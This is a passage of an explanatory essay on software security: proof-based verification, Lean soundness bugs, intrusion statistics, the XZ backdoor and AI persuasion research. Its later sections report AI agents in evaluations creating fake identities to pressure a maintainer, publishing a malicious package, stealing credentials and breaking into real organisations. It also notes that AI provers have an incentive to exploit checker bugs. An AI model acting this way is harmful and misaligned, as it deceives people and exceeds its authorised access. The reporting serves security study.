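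Unwritten rules also make repairs harder. A bounds check is correct whatever the service is for, but repairing a permission flaw requires knowing who should keep access. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, a substantial fraction of the AI-written patches blocked the attack but broke the feature, in some cases by denying everyone access, which a test of the attack alone would not have caught.

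More business rules may be moving out of code and into written instructions, which an AI model interprets afresh in each conversation. Companies have begun to let AI agents handle bookings and other customer requests, and these instructions set part of what the agents are allowed to do. *AgenTest* (2026) gives the example of an agent that changes another customer's reservation without verifying who is asking. In ordinary software, a tester could look for the missing check in the code, but an agent's business rules may not be in the code, or available in any explicit form.

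### Does the defender know more than the attacker?

Defenders ought to have an advantage in finding logic flaws because they usually have the source code and can ask what the program is supposed to do.

Having the source code gives defenders less of an advantage than it used to. The administration tool in Google's case was open source, so the criminals could read all of it. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, and that they have used this to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. The download service is harder to examine because its code never leaves the company's servers. An outsider sees only the replies to requests, and tools that test a running application can cover only the parts they can reach. Defenders of hosted services therefore still have an advantage, at least until someone steals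 the code.

Knowing what the code is meant to do helps defenders less than one might expect, because an attacker needs to know so little of it. Almost every service is supposed to keep each customer's invoices private from strangers, and none is supposed to let people log in without a password. A model can guess this from the name of a function. The defender's private knowledge matters more for rules such as the 30-day limit, where an outsider wouldn't know that anything was wrong. Breaking that rule isn't worth much, but breaking an unwritten rule about who may approve a payment could be worth millions.

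The defender's search tool doesn't automatically have access to what the defender's staff know. Suppose both sides can read the code and each runs a search that finds 63% of access-control flaws, as Duarte and colleagues' system did. If the searches succeed independently, the attacker alone will find about 23% of the flaws, or fewer if the searches overlap more. To do better, the defender has to give the tool something the attacker doesn't have, such as the staff's knowledge.

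*BACGUARD* (2026) describes a filter that blocks requests for other people's data while an application is running, and says that the filter needs records of who owns what to do this effectively. It raised no false alarms in 1,732 realistic requests. That is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 0.22%. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would wrongly refuse 2,200 customer requests daily.

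Defenders can also use what they know to create the crash that logic flaws lack. The download service's engineers could add one line just before a file leaves the server:

```python
assert file.owner == user or user in file.shared_with
```

The line halts the program if the person receiving the file neither owns it nor has the owner's permission. A fuzzer that would otherwise have downloaded file 1042 without detecting a problem now gets an error report, and an AI searcher can check whether a flaw it has found is real. An attacker can add the same line to a copy of an open-source program, but not to a service running on somebody else's machines. The line checks only the requests that someone sends, so a test run can still miss the one that breaks the rule. Covering every possible request takes a proof that the program follows the rule, which has to be written into a specification.

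## Can mathematical proof rule out the remaining flaws?

No tester could send the download service every possible request. If the user, the file number and the length are each 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁹⁶ possible requests, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 2.5 trillion years. Formal verification covers every request at once because it proves properties of the program from its text instead of running it.

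Here is the function again, with the two missing checks added:

```c
void send_file(Connection *c, int user, int file_id, int length) {
    File f = load_file(file_id);
    if (!may_read(user, file_id)) return;
    if (length < 0 || length > f.size) return;
    send_bytes(c, f.data, length);
}
```

Suppose the specification requires that the function send a user only bytes from the requested file, and only if the user has permission to read it. A request that fails either the permission check or the length check gets nothing. If a request passes both, the user has permission and the requested length fits within the file. These two cases cover all 2⁹⁶ requests.

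A machine-checked proof needs more detail than this. It has to show that `load_file` reports the file's true size, that `may_read` follows the owner's rule, and that nothing changes between the checks and the last line. If the owner stops sharing the file at that moment, and another processor core records the change, the function may send a file that the user is no longer allowed to read. The finished theorem has the form

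If *T* holds, then for every input *x*, the program's behaviour on *x* meets the specification.

*T* stands for all the assumptions about the trusted computing base. The theorem gives little assurance if *T* is false or the specification is wrong.

### Attacks that nobody listed

A proof can also exclude attacks its author never thought of. The worst attacks let an attacker run their own instructions inside the victim's program, which means they can make it do anything, including what its specification forbids. So if a valid proof shows that the program never does anything the specification forbids, no input can give an attacker that control.

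An online service that adds positive numbers might have a specification that requires only that every answer is positive. An attacker who took over the service could make it answer zero. A proof that the service meets its specification rules out that answer and therefore rules out the takeover, even though the specification contains nothing about buffers, injection or attackers. So proofs protect against deliberate subversion as well as mistakes. This argument became more pressing in 2026, as AI systems got better at inventing attacks.

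The argument is much weaker for leaks. The adding service could encode the administrator's password as a large positive number, send it to a stranger and still meet its specification. To exclude this, the specification has to require the correct sum and nothing else, and proving that the service meets it takes more work.

### Twenty person-years for one kernel

The best-known program with such a complete specification is seL4. It is a microkernel, an operating system core that does only the most basic jobs and leaves the rest, such as device drivers, to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C do what the specification describes. The developers have since extended the proof upwards to security and downwards to machine code, so on some processors it now has five layers:

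1. Security properties, such as that one program can't change another's data without authorisation.
2. An abstract specification of what each request to the kernel does.
3. A detailed specification that adds the data structures and algorithms.
4. The C code.
5. The machine instructions that the processor runs.

For layers 2 to 5, each proof shows that the lower layer does only what the layer above allows. The developers can therefore prove a security property of the short abstract specification and know that it also holds for the C code.

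Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that are true before and after every request. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type, which a use-after-free would violate. To delete an object quickly, seL4 compares a single pointer, and a chain of invariants shows that this comparison is enough to make the deletion safe everywhere. In Rust, a shortcut like this would probably need unsafe code, which a reviewer would have to check by eye.

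Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including nine spent on reusable tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel would need six person-years of proof. Student projects and other early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the proof revealed another 144. Most were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

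The work needed for later changes varied enormously. The team designed and wrote one new system call in a day and repaired the proof in less than a week. Another feature changed under 5% of the code but broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the team finished that proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including boot code, and in assumptions about the compiler and hardware. The comparison is more informative than the verified code's record alone because the same careful team wrote both parts. It also suggests that an attacker should look for flaws in the unverified code and the assumptions.

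The project publishes a list of those places. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof takes the following for granted:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in the right starting state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write to memory directly don't overwrite the kernel.
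- For secrecy, the model includes every channel through which information can leak.

The developers know the last assumption is false. Their secrecy proof covers what programs can learn from data stored in the kernel, but not from how long an operation takes. The multicore version of seL4 is also still unverified.

### Hackers against a helicopter

Years of ordinary use can't show how well verified software holds up against skilled attackers. The US defence research agency DARPA tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers first developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter. Specialists then applied the tools to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter whose software only Boeing engineers could see. Professional penetration testers assessed both vehicles at the start, and DARPA used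 simulated attacks to test the new software.

Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* reports that DARPA loaded the new software into the helicopter's flight control computer and invited expert hackers to break in. They tried repeatedly and never gained unauthorised control, although hackers with direct, privileged access to software almost always find a way in.

The testers found numerous vulnerabilities during the programme, so the final result is probably due in part to repairs made along the way. It is still good evidence that verified software can withstand attackers who would defeat ordinary software. The developers also had an unusual advantage, because they could choose which functions to include and redesign the software to suit the proof.

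### A verified library under attack

A more recent test used an AI attacker and an AI-written program. In 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

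*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author set a Claude agent to attack the lean-zip library in April 2026. The author removed the theorems and documentation beforehand, in case the agent gave up when it learned that the code "had no bugs". The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 hostile files by hand, based on past zlib flaws. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code in 105,823,818 executions, but it did find two other flaws.

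One flaw was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. Each item in a ZIP file has a header that includes the item's size. The program reserved that much memory without comparing the listed size with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive whose header listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, with the extra 24 for its own records. A 64-bit number can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1, and larger results wrap round to zero, so for the largest possible *n* the sum is

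(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 23, after wrapping round

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read an almost unlimited amount of data into them. The runtime is written in C++, and every proof about a running Lean program assumes the runtime is correct. The flaw affected every version of Lean up to that time.

The clean result for lean-zip's own code is weaker evidence for proof than it seems, because Lean is a memory-safe language and even unproved Lean code should contain few memory errors. The theorem mainly guarantees that decompression returns the right data, which a search for crashes doesn't test. It also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker sends files that no normal compressor would produce.

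Both flaws were triggered by the same unchecked number in the archive's header. If the archive code had been proved never to request more memory than the file could need, neither attack would have worked on lean-zip. The runtime would still have contained the overflow, but lean-zip could not have triggered it. Extending a proof to more of a program can therefore also reduce the damage from errors in its trusted computing base.

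### When the proof checker is wrong

Lean's trusted computing base also includes its kernel, a relatively small program that checks every step of a proof and is unrelated to an operating system kernel. A checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. In principle, one soundness bug is enough to make the checker untrustworthy, because anyone who can prove a single contradiction can use it to prove any statement.

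On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof assistant Lean accepted the proof, although it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the error to a bug in Lean's kernel and reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers say they pushed a fix within an hour of his report, in an account that skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

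The bug was in how the kernel checked definitions of data types that contain other data types. The kernel generates a simplified copy of such a definition and checks the copy. Any part of the original that had no effect on the stored data disappeared from the copy, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could put an invalid expression there and use it later to derive a contradiction.

Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, should have caught this, because it did check that part of the definition. But a week-old version of nanoda had a different bug, and it accepted the false proof too. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

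Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reported the problem to a security mailing list on 2 August with a demonstration that 0 = 1. He wrote that no stable release contained the fix yet, but the release notes (Lean, 2026) date a corrected version to 28 July. He recommended that organisations recheck existing proofs with a repaired kernel. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, told users that such bugs are "going to keep happening."

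He was right. According to Lean's records, Patrick Hulin had already found another soundness bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was fixed on 22 July. Lean's release of 21 August fixed several more problems, some of them reported by an OpenAI researcher who used the company's internal models.

| Flaw in Lean | Fixed | Could nanoda catch a false proof that used it? |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel skipped part of a data type's definition | 28 July | Yes, but not the week-old version |
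| Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | 21 August | Yes |
| The kernel misjudged whether certain expressions were propositions | 21 August | No, it made the same mistake |
| A counter of references to an object could overflow | 21 August | Yes |

The counter problem was a memory error. When the count overflowed, Lean could free an object still in use, and an attacker could exploit this use-after-free in the kernel to prove a contradiction. So the same kind of flaw that lets an intruder take over a server could also make a proof checker accept a false theorem.

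In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated another false proof. The proof used a flaw in a function, outside the kernel, that cuts up text. Other proof checkers have had similar problems. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle, the system that checks most of seL4's proof.

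These bugs probably haven't invalidated many proofs written in good faith. The Collatz trick required a program that sent a malformed definition straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's normal input checks, which would have rejected it. An engineer trying to write a valid proof would be unlikely to do this by accident. But an AI system rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof has a reason to search for such tricks, and so does an attacker who wants others to trust a faulty program.

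A second checker helps against this if its bugs are different. Nanoda would have caught two of the false proofs in the table, and a third once its own bug was fixed. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug because its developers had copied that part of the official kernel's design. Two checkers give much less protection when they derive from the same design, as do layers of defence that use the same library.

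### Four ways a proved program can still fail

**The specification may be wrong.** If the download service's owner wants a 30-day limit and the specification allows 90, a proof guarantees that customers get 90. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the specification is a third the size of the code, uses simpler concepts, and excludes whole classes of bugs. That makes mistakes easier to find, but some remain even in expert work. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real-world libraries, including an Amazon encryption library.

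**The trusted computing base may be faulty.** Lean's runtime and kernel are clear examples. The memory errors that Bae found in Rust's standard library could undermine a proof about a Rust program that relies on it. Developers can move some of these components out of the trusted base by verifying them. On supported processors, seL4's developers no longer need to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool checks the compiled machine code.

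**The physical machine may do things the model leaves out.** Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit speculative execution, can defeat even the length check in `send_file`. If the processor wrongly guesses that a length is acceptable, it may briefly read beyond the end of the file before cancelling that work. The read still leaves a trace in the processor's cache, and an attacker may be able to work out the secret data from how quickly later operations run. The proof remains correct for the model, in which the program never reads those bytes.

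Timing can reveal secrets in simpler ways too. Suppose a program compares passwords one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. An attacker who can measure the delay precisely can find the letters one at a time, so a password of eight lowercase letters takes at most 208 guesses instead of up to about 209 billion. A proof that the program accepts only the correct password would still hold.

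Rowhammer is an attack on the memory chips themselves. Reading one row of memory cells repeatedly and quickly can disturb the next row and change a stored 0 to a 1. If that bit records whether a stranger may read a file, the permission changes even though no instruction changed it. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, one contributor says such attacks undermine the axioms that a proof takes for granted.

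**A cryptographic assumption may be false.** The download service might recognise customers by a digitally signed token. A proof can show that nobody gets a file without a valid signature, and that forging one would require solving a certain mathematical problem. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, though mathematicians have long tried and failed to solve it efficiently, which is good evidence that it is. In 2022, two researchers took about an hour on a single processor core to break SIKE, an encryption method that had survived several rounds of a US government competition.

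| Gap | What can narrow it |
|---|---|
| Wrong specification | Ask the owner to review it, and test it on examples |
| Faulty trusted computing base | Verify more components, and use checkers with separate designs |
| Physics outside the model | Include timing in the model, or change the chip |
| False cryptographic assumption | Combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both |

### Can anyone specify the world?

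Some researchers want to use proof for much more than ruling out software flaws. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for building powerful AI systems that provably meet specified requirements. Even a superhuman intelligence cannot break a valid proof or do what is mathematically impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed programs that carry their own proofs, and hardware that will not run a program without one.

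Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, while the dangers people care about are physical. To connect the two, someone has to describe the relevant part of the world and measure its current state accurately. He doubts anyone can do this for the most serious threats. For example, a proof that a laboratory machine will never make a dangerous virus would need a model of what every possible virus does to the human body.

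Tegmark and Omohundro's claim about valid proofs is correct, but an attacker doesn't have to break one. In July 2026, getting an invalid proof accepted was enough. An attacker can also make one of a valid proof's assumptions false, as Rowhammer does.

Dickson's objection is strongest when the specification mentions people, bodies or harm. It is much weaker for a bounds check or an operating system's rules about who may write to which memory. Engineers defined bytes, accounts and permissions, so they can describe them exactly. They can reasonably hope to prove that the service sends file 1041 only to account 7, but not that the person using the account is its owner.

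The dispute therefore matters less for eliminating bug classes than for controlling AI in general, because most of the flaws in question are inside the machine, where a specification is possible. Dickson's objection still applies to the hardware, since a chip is a physical object and any mathematical model of it is incomplete.

### Letting an untrusted AI write the proof

Finding a proof can take experts months, but checking one is routine, because each step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. Even an untrusted AI system can therefore write the proof. If it makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof and the system tries again. People have to trust only the specification, the checker and the rest of the trusted computing base.

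Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, applied this idea to cryptographic code already in use. They work at the verification company Runtime Verification. Their method has four stages:

1. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean.
2. People write the specification, or take one from a library of mathematical definitions.
3. People and AI systems write the proof.
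4. Lean's kernel checks the result.

The main example is a short function that chooses how far to shrink a problem in one round of a calculation. It picks the smallest of several limits. An AI system called Aleph proved that the result never exceeds the permitted maximum, and that it never exceeds the distance to the final target. In the first proof, Aleph also found that one of the conditions people had expected to need was unnecessary.

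These theorems are easy, since the smallest of several numbers can't exceed any of them, but they show why people have to read specifications carefully. The second theorem, as printed, covers only the case in which no further input is waiting. The result also stays within the limit in the function's other branch, which handles waiting input, but someone who read only the English description would think Aleph had already proved that.

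Klaus and colleagues report that AI did well on routine arithmetic and on following a program's branches. People still had to find the invariants for loops, choose the mathematical definitions and design the specifications. The tools can't yet handle unsafe Rust. Independent researchers also found that one of the two translators sometimes changes a program's meaning, so even a correct proof about the translated program may not hold for the original.

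In May 2026 they also wrote that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof. Within two months, the kernel had accepted an invalid AI-assisted proof. Their reasoning still holds for a checker without bugs. Defenders can get closer to that by using several up-to-date checkers and not letting the AI's own code run alongside them.

Other projects have given AI more of the work. Paraskevopoulou, in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, used Claude to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves a program's meaning. She guided the work but wrote none of the proof code. Claude used as a template the proof for a closely related stage, which had taken human experts several months. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another, with verification,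 and that this took about two person-days of human work. The company estimates that people would have needed 2.75 years to do the same job, which would mean that AI reduced the human labour by a factor of more than 300. Both projects started from something experts had already worked out, so the labour savings on new code would probably be smaller.

Larger programs are a harder problem, because every new feature has to preserve the invariants of all the old ones. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates from limited data, mostly from seL4, that the effort grows with the square of the code's size. If 10,000 lines take 20 person-years and AI makes the work *s* times faster, then *n* lines take

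20 × (*n* / 10,000)² / *s* person-years

| Program | Lines of code | Without AI | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Firecracker, which separates cloud customers | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| KVM, which does a similar job inside Linux | 150,000 | 4,500 | 450 | 45 |
| All of Linux | 40 million | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

On this estimate, a hundredfold speed-up lets the same budget cover only ten times as much code. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers a threefold to tenfold speed-up most plausible over the next few years and recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. Firecracker is a good candidate because it is a boundary that a hostile cloud customer has to cross.

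The square law may overestimate the effort for code that engineers can divide into independent parts. Five parts of 10,000 lines each would take a total of 100 person-years to verify without AI, compared with 500 for a single program of 50,000 lines. The team would also have to prove that the parts work together correctly, which takes little work only if the connections between them are simple. seL4's developers made similar choices when they kept device drivers out of the kernel and limited the points at which one operation could interrupt another.

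AI can also draft the specification, but somebody then has to confirm that it describes what the owner wants. This means reading one sentence for the download service's permission rule, but 4,900 lines for seL4's abstract specification. For a web browser, which has to handle almost any page anyone might write, even listing the behaviours people want would be a major project.

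## Can an attacker get in through people and suppliers instead?

Even if every line of the download service's code were correct, an attacker could phone its support desk, claim to be customer 7 and ask for a new password. An attacker could also put hostile code into a third-party library that the service's engineers download. Intruders already use both routes, and two large yearly studies indicate how often.

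### How intrusions begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on data from almost a hundred organisations and covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Kutscher covers Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Both report how the intruder first got in, if investigators could work that out.

| First step | Verizon | Kutscher |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
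| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Deception by phone or with an invented story | 6% | 11% |
| Stolen or misused passwords | 13% | 9% |
| Taking over another intruder's access | no figure | 10% |
| A hostile or hacked website | no figure | 8% |
| An insider | left out | 6% |
| A supplier or other third party | counted separately | 5% |

The figures for software flaws nearly match, but those for suppliers look very different. Verizon finds third parties involved in 48% of all breaches, which seems to include any breach in which a supplier's service or software played a part. A breach through a flaw in a supplier's software could therefore count towards both Verizon's 48% and its 31%. Kutscher counts only cases where the intruder first got into another organisation's accounts or systems and used them to reach the victim.

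Passwords also matter more than the table suggests, because intruders often steal them after getting in. According to the password company Passwork's summary of Verizon's data, credential abuse occurs at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share that begin with it.

### How much could better code prevent?

In 2025, 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated began with the exploitation of a software flaw. Without exploitable flaws, those attackers would have needed another way in. The true share of intrusions that depended on a flaw is probably higher. Kutscher counts only flaws listed in the public vulnerability catalogue, which would leave out a missing permission check in a service a company wrote for itself. Some of the intruders who took over another group's access, or came in through a supplier, also depended on a flaw that somebody had exploited earlier.

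If every case that began with another intruder's access, a website, a third party or a miscellaneous cause traced back to a software flaw, the share of cases due to software flaws would rise to 68%. That figure is too high, because the miscellaneous cases include guessed passwords. The other 32% began with phishing, stolen passwords or an insider, and correct code would have done little to keep those intruders out.

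Memory safety could prevent only part of this. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were a missing authorisation check in SAP NetWeaver, an authentication error in Oracle's business software, and a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint that turned untrusted data into live program objects. None of them is a memory error, though a design that accepts only plain data would prevent flaws like the SharePoint one.

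These percentages also come from attackers who could choose any route. If software flaws disappeared and three quarters of the attackers who relied on them succeeded by another route, 100 intrusions would fall only to 92. This shift may already be happening in cloud services. SecurityWeek reports that exploits were the first step in only 6% of Mandiant's cloud cases, compared with 23% for voice phishing, 17% for third parties and 16% for stolen credentials. Cloud providers maintain much of the software an intruder could attack, so the customer's logins and staff are often easier targets.

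Email phishing looks like another example. Its share of Mandiant's cases fell from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing rose to second place. But Mandiant refined its categories in 2025 to separate live conversations from emails, so some of the change may be relabelling.

Better code can still help after an attacker has deceived someone. An intruder with an employee's password usually wants more access than that employee has, and may need a flaw like Copy Fail to get it. The 32% and 68% figures cover only how intrusions begin, so hardening code could also prevent some of the damage in the remaining cases.

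### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-known attack to exploit a software supplier's trust took about two years and targeted XZ Utils, a free set of tools for compressing data. Many Linux systems load its library into OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier on Security, 2024) reports that one unpaid engineer, Lasse Collin, maintained the project.

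In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan made their first known contribution, which was to libarchive, a different project from XZ. It replaced a function with a less secure variant, and nobody noticed. The next year Tan sent a patch to the XZ mailing list. Soon two newcomers, first Jigar Kumar and then Dennis Ens, began complaining that Collin was too slow.

According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Ens asked on 19 May 2022 whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised, said that Tan had been helping him privately and might take on a bigger role, and added that "my resources are too limited". On 7 June, Kumar wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer."

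LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that people widely believe these accounts were fake identities created to push Collin into accepting another maintainer. It also points out that volunteers often get messages like these from real users, so Collin had little reason to suspect a plot.

Tan eventually became co-maintainer and, according to The Intercept (2024), could then add code without anyone's approval. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ contained a backdoor, a hidden way in that would have let the attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024, by accident according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*.

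The attacker didn't need to find a flaw in XZ, because a maintainer can add one. The attack was slow and uncertain, but it nearly gave the attacker access to a huge number of servers at once. Fake users helped a great deal by making the overworked existing maintainer feel that he was letting people down.

### What AI agents have tried

Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that criminals were already using AI against people on a large scale, while most AI attacks on software were still research projects. Their finding about software is now out of date. AI agents have also since tried to deceive people without being told to.

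*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking exercise for AI agents on simulated networks. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

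In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being careful.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about a fifth, included at least one such action. That is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one continuous effort, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and some instructions wrongly led agents to think the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI also can't say whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people.

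The agent closely resembled Jia Tan, but it acted within four days, between 25 and 28 July 2026. New accounts pushing unfamiliar code are easy to distrust, whereas Tan had spent months sending useful patches first. An AI attacker could do that too, and would lose very little by waiting. But nobody has shown that a model can keep up such a deception for two years, and one refusal isn't much evidence about how other maintainers would respond.

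In a separate test, Mythos 5 reached real victims without persuading anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers download Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One was a scanner that a security company used to check new packages for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems.

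Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, and the model concluded that it was in a simulation. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package, a good result for monitoring, but 15 systems had already run it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. Being able to write difficult exploits evidently doesn't stop a model from using easier methods.

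### How persuasive is AI?

Neither incident provides much evidence on whether AI is better than a human fraudster at persuading people. The best evidence on persuasion is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

In the first, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

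For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they still lost to it by 4.1 points. The researchers then made the AI write at human speed and length, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

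In the third experiment, the AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. The fourth measured donations. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

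### From donors to administrators

The share of people who gave anything is a closer comparison to a password-reset request than the average gift is, because an administrator either grants the request or refuses it. On that measure, AI beat the canvassers by only six percentage points.

Six percentage points could still matter a great deal to an attacker who needs only one person to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human fraudster has a 2% chance of deceiving each of a company's 50 administrators, who decide independently and don't warn each other. The fraudster then has a 64% chance of deceiving at least one. If AI raised the chance for each administrator to 8%, the overall chance would be over 98%.

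Administrators may well respond differently from the donors. The donors had volunteered for a study, had no reason to suspect a trick, and could lose at most a pound. An administrator may have training and a written procedure to follow, and could be fired for a mistake. They can also hang up and call the employee back on a known number.

The study also used text, where AI could overwhelm people with information. AI may lose most of that advantage on the phone, because a caller can talk only as fast as the other person can listen. This matters because voice phishing is now more common than email phishing in Mandiant's cases, and Verizon reports that simulated attacks by phone and text message succeed 40% more often than those by email. But when the researchers slowed the AI down, it still did as well as coached elite debaters, and few criminals can hire people that skilled for every call.

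Participants were hardly any more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims they heard were false. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's influence on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That decline offers little protection against an attacker who wants a password reset, because the administrator has to believe the story for only a few minutes.

Studies of phishing emails are closer to the attacker's task, but they provide weaker evidence. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants gave AI-written emails an average of 4.17 for realism, while another group gave a comparison set of phishing emails 3.77. More personal emails aroused less suspicion. But the participants were rating examples, and people may behave differently with their own inbox. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, cites research in which 46.67% of recipients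 clicked on emails written by AI agents. Seven clicks out of 15 would give that percentage, so the study may have had few recipients.

### Removing classes of deception

Training people to spot lies is like finding bugs one at a time, because it has to work for every employee and every new lie. Engineers can also change a system so that an attacker gains less from a successful lie.

Passkeys do this for logins. When a customer of the download service creates a passkey, their phone or laptop generates a linked pair of keys and gives the service only the public one. At each login, the service sends a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature. The customer never types a secret that someone else could reuse. The passkey also works only at the web address where the customer created it, so even if a perfect copy of the site at another address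 fools the customer, the device has no passkey to use there.

So a passkey blocks fake login pages, however persuasive the attacker is. Stolen credentials, email phishing and voice phishing together account for 26% of the first steps in Mandiant's cases, compared with 32% for software flaws. Passkeys might prevent up to about a quarter of first steps, but the real share is lower because some phishing delivers malware and some callers want something other than a password.

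Kutscher describes two long campaigns that show what kinds of attack would remain. In one, callers pretended to be employees and asked help desks to reset the employees' passwords and change their second login step. Passkeys would not prevent this if a help desk will replace a lost one after a phone call. In the other, callers persuaded employees to approve a hostile version of a legitimate business application. An employee who logged in with a passkey could still approve it.

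Reproducible builds protect the step between source code and the program that people install. Normally, two engineers who compile the same source may get slightly different files, because the compiler records details such as the time. If the project removes these differences, everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Anyone can then catch an attacker who secretly changes the program on the project's build server, by rebuilding the program and comparing the two files.

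This would not have been enough to expose the XZ backdoor. Part of it was in the packages Tan released but not in the public source code repository, and Linux distributions built their versions from the packages. Rebuilding from the same package would have reproduced the backdoor. Comparing the package with the repository would have revealed a difference, but such packages often contain extra files generated by a tool, so somebody would still have had to recognise the harmful one.

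Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access they need. Suppose the download service has 200,000 customers and 1,000 support employees. If every employee can open every customer's files, an attacker who deceives one employee can reach all of them. Limiting each employee to 200 assigned customers reduces that exposure to 200. An attacker who tried all 1,000 employees and fooled 5% of them would then reach the files of 10,000 customers, which is a twentieth of the total but still a serious breach.

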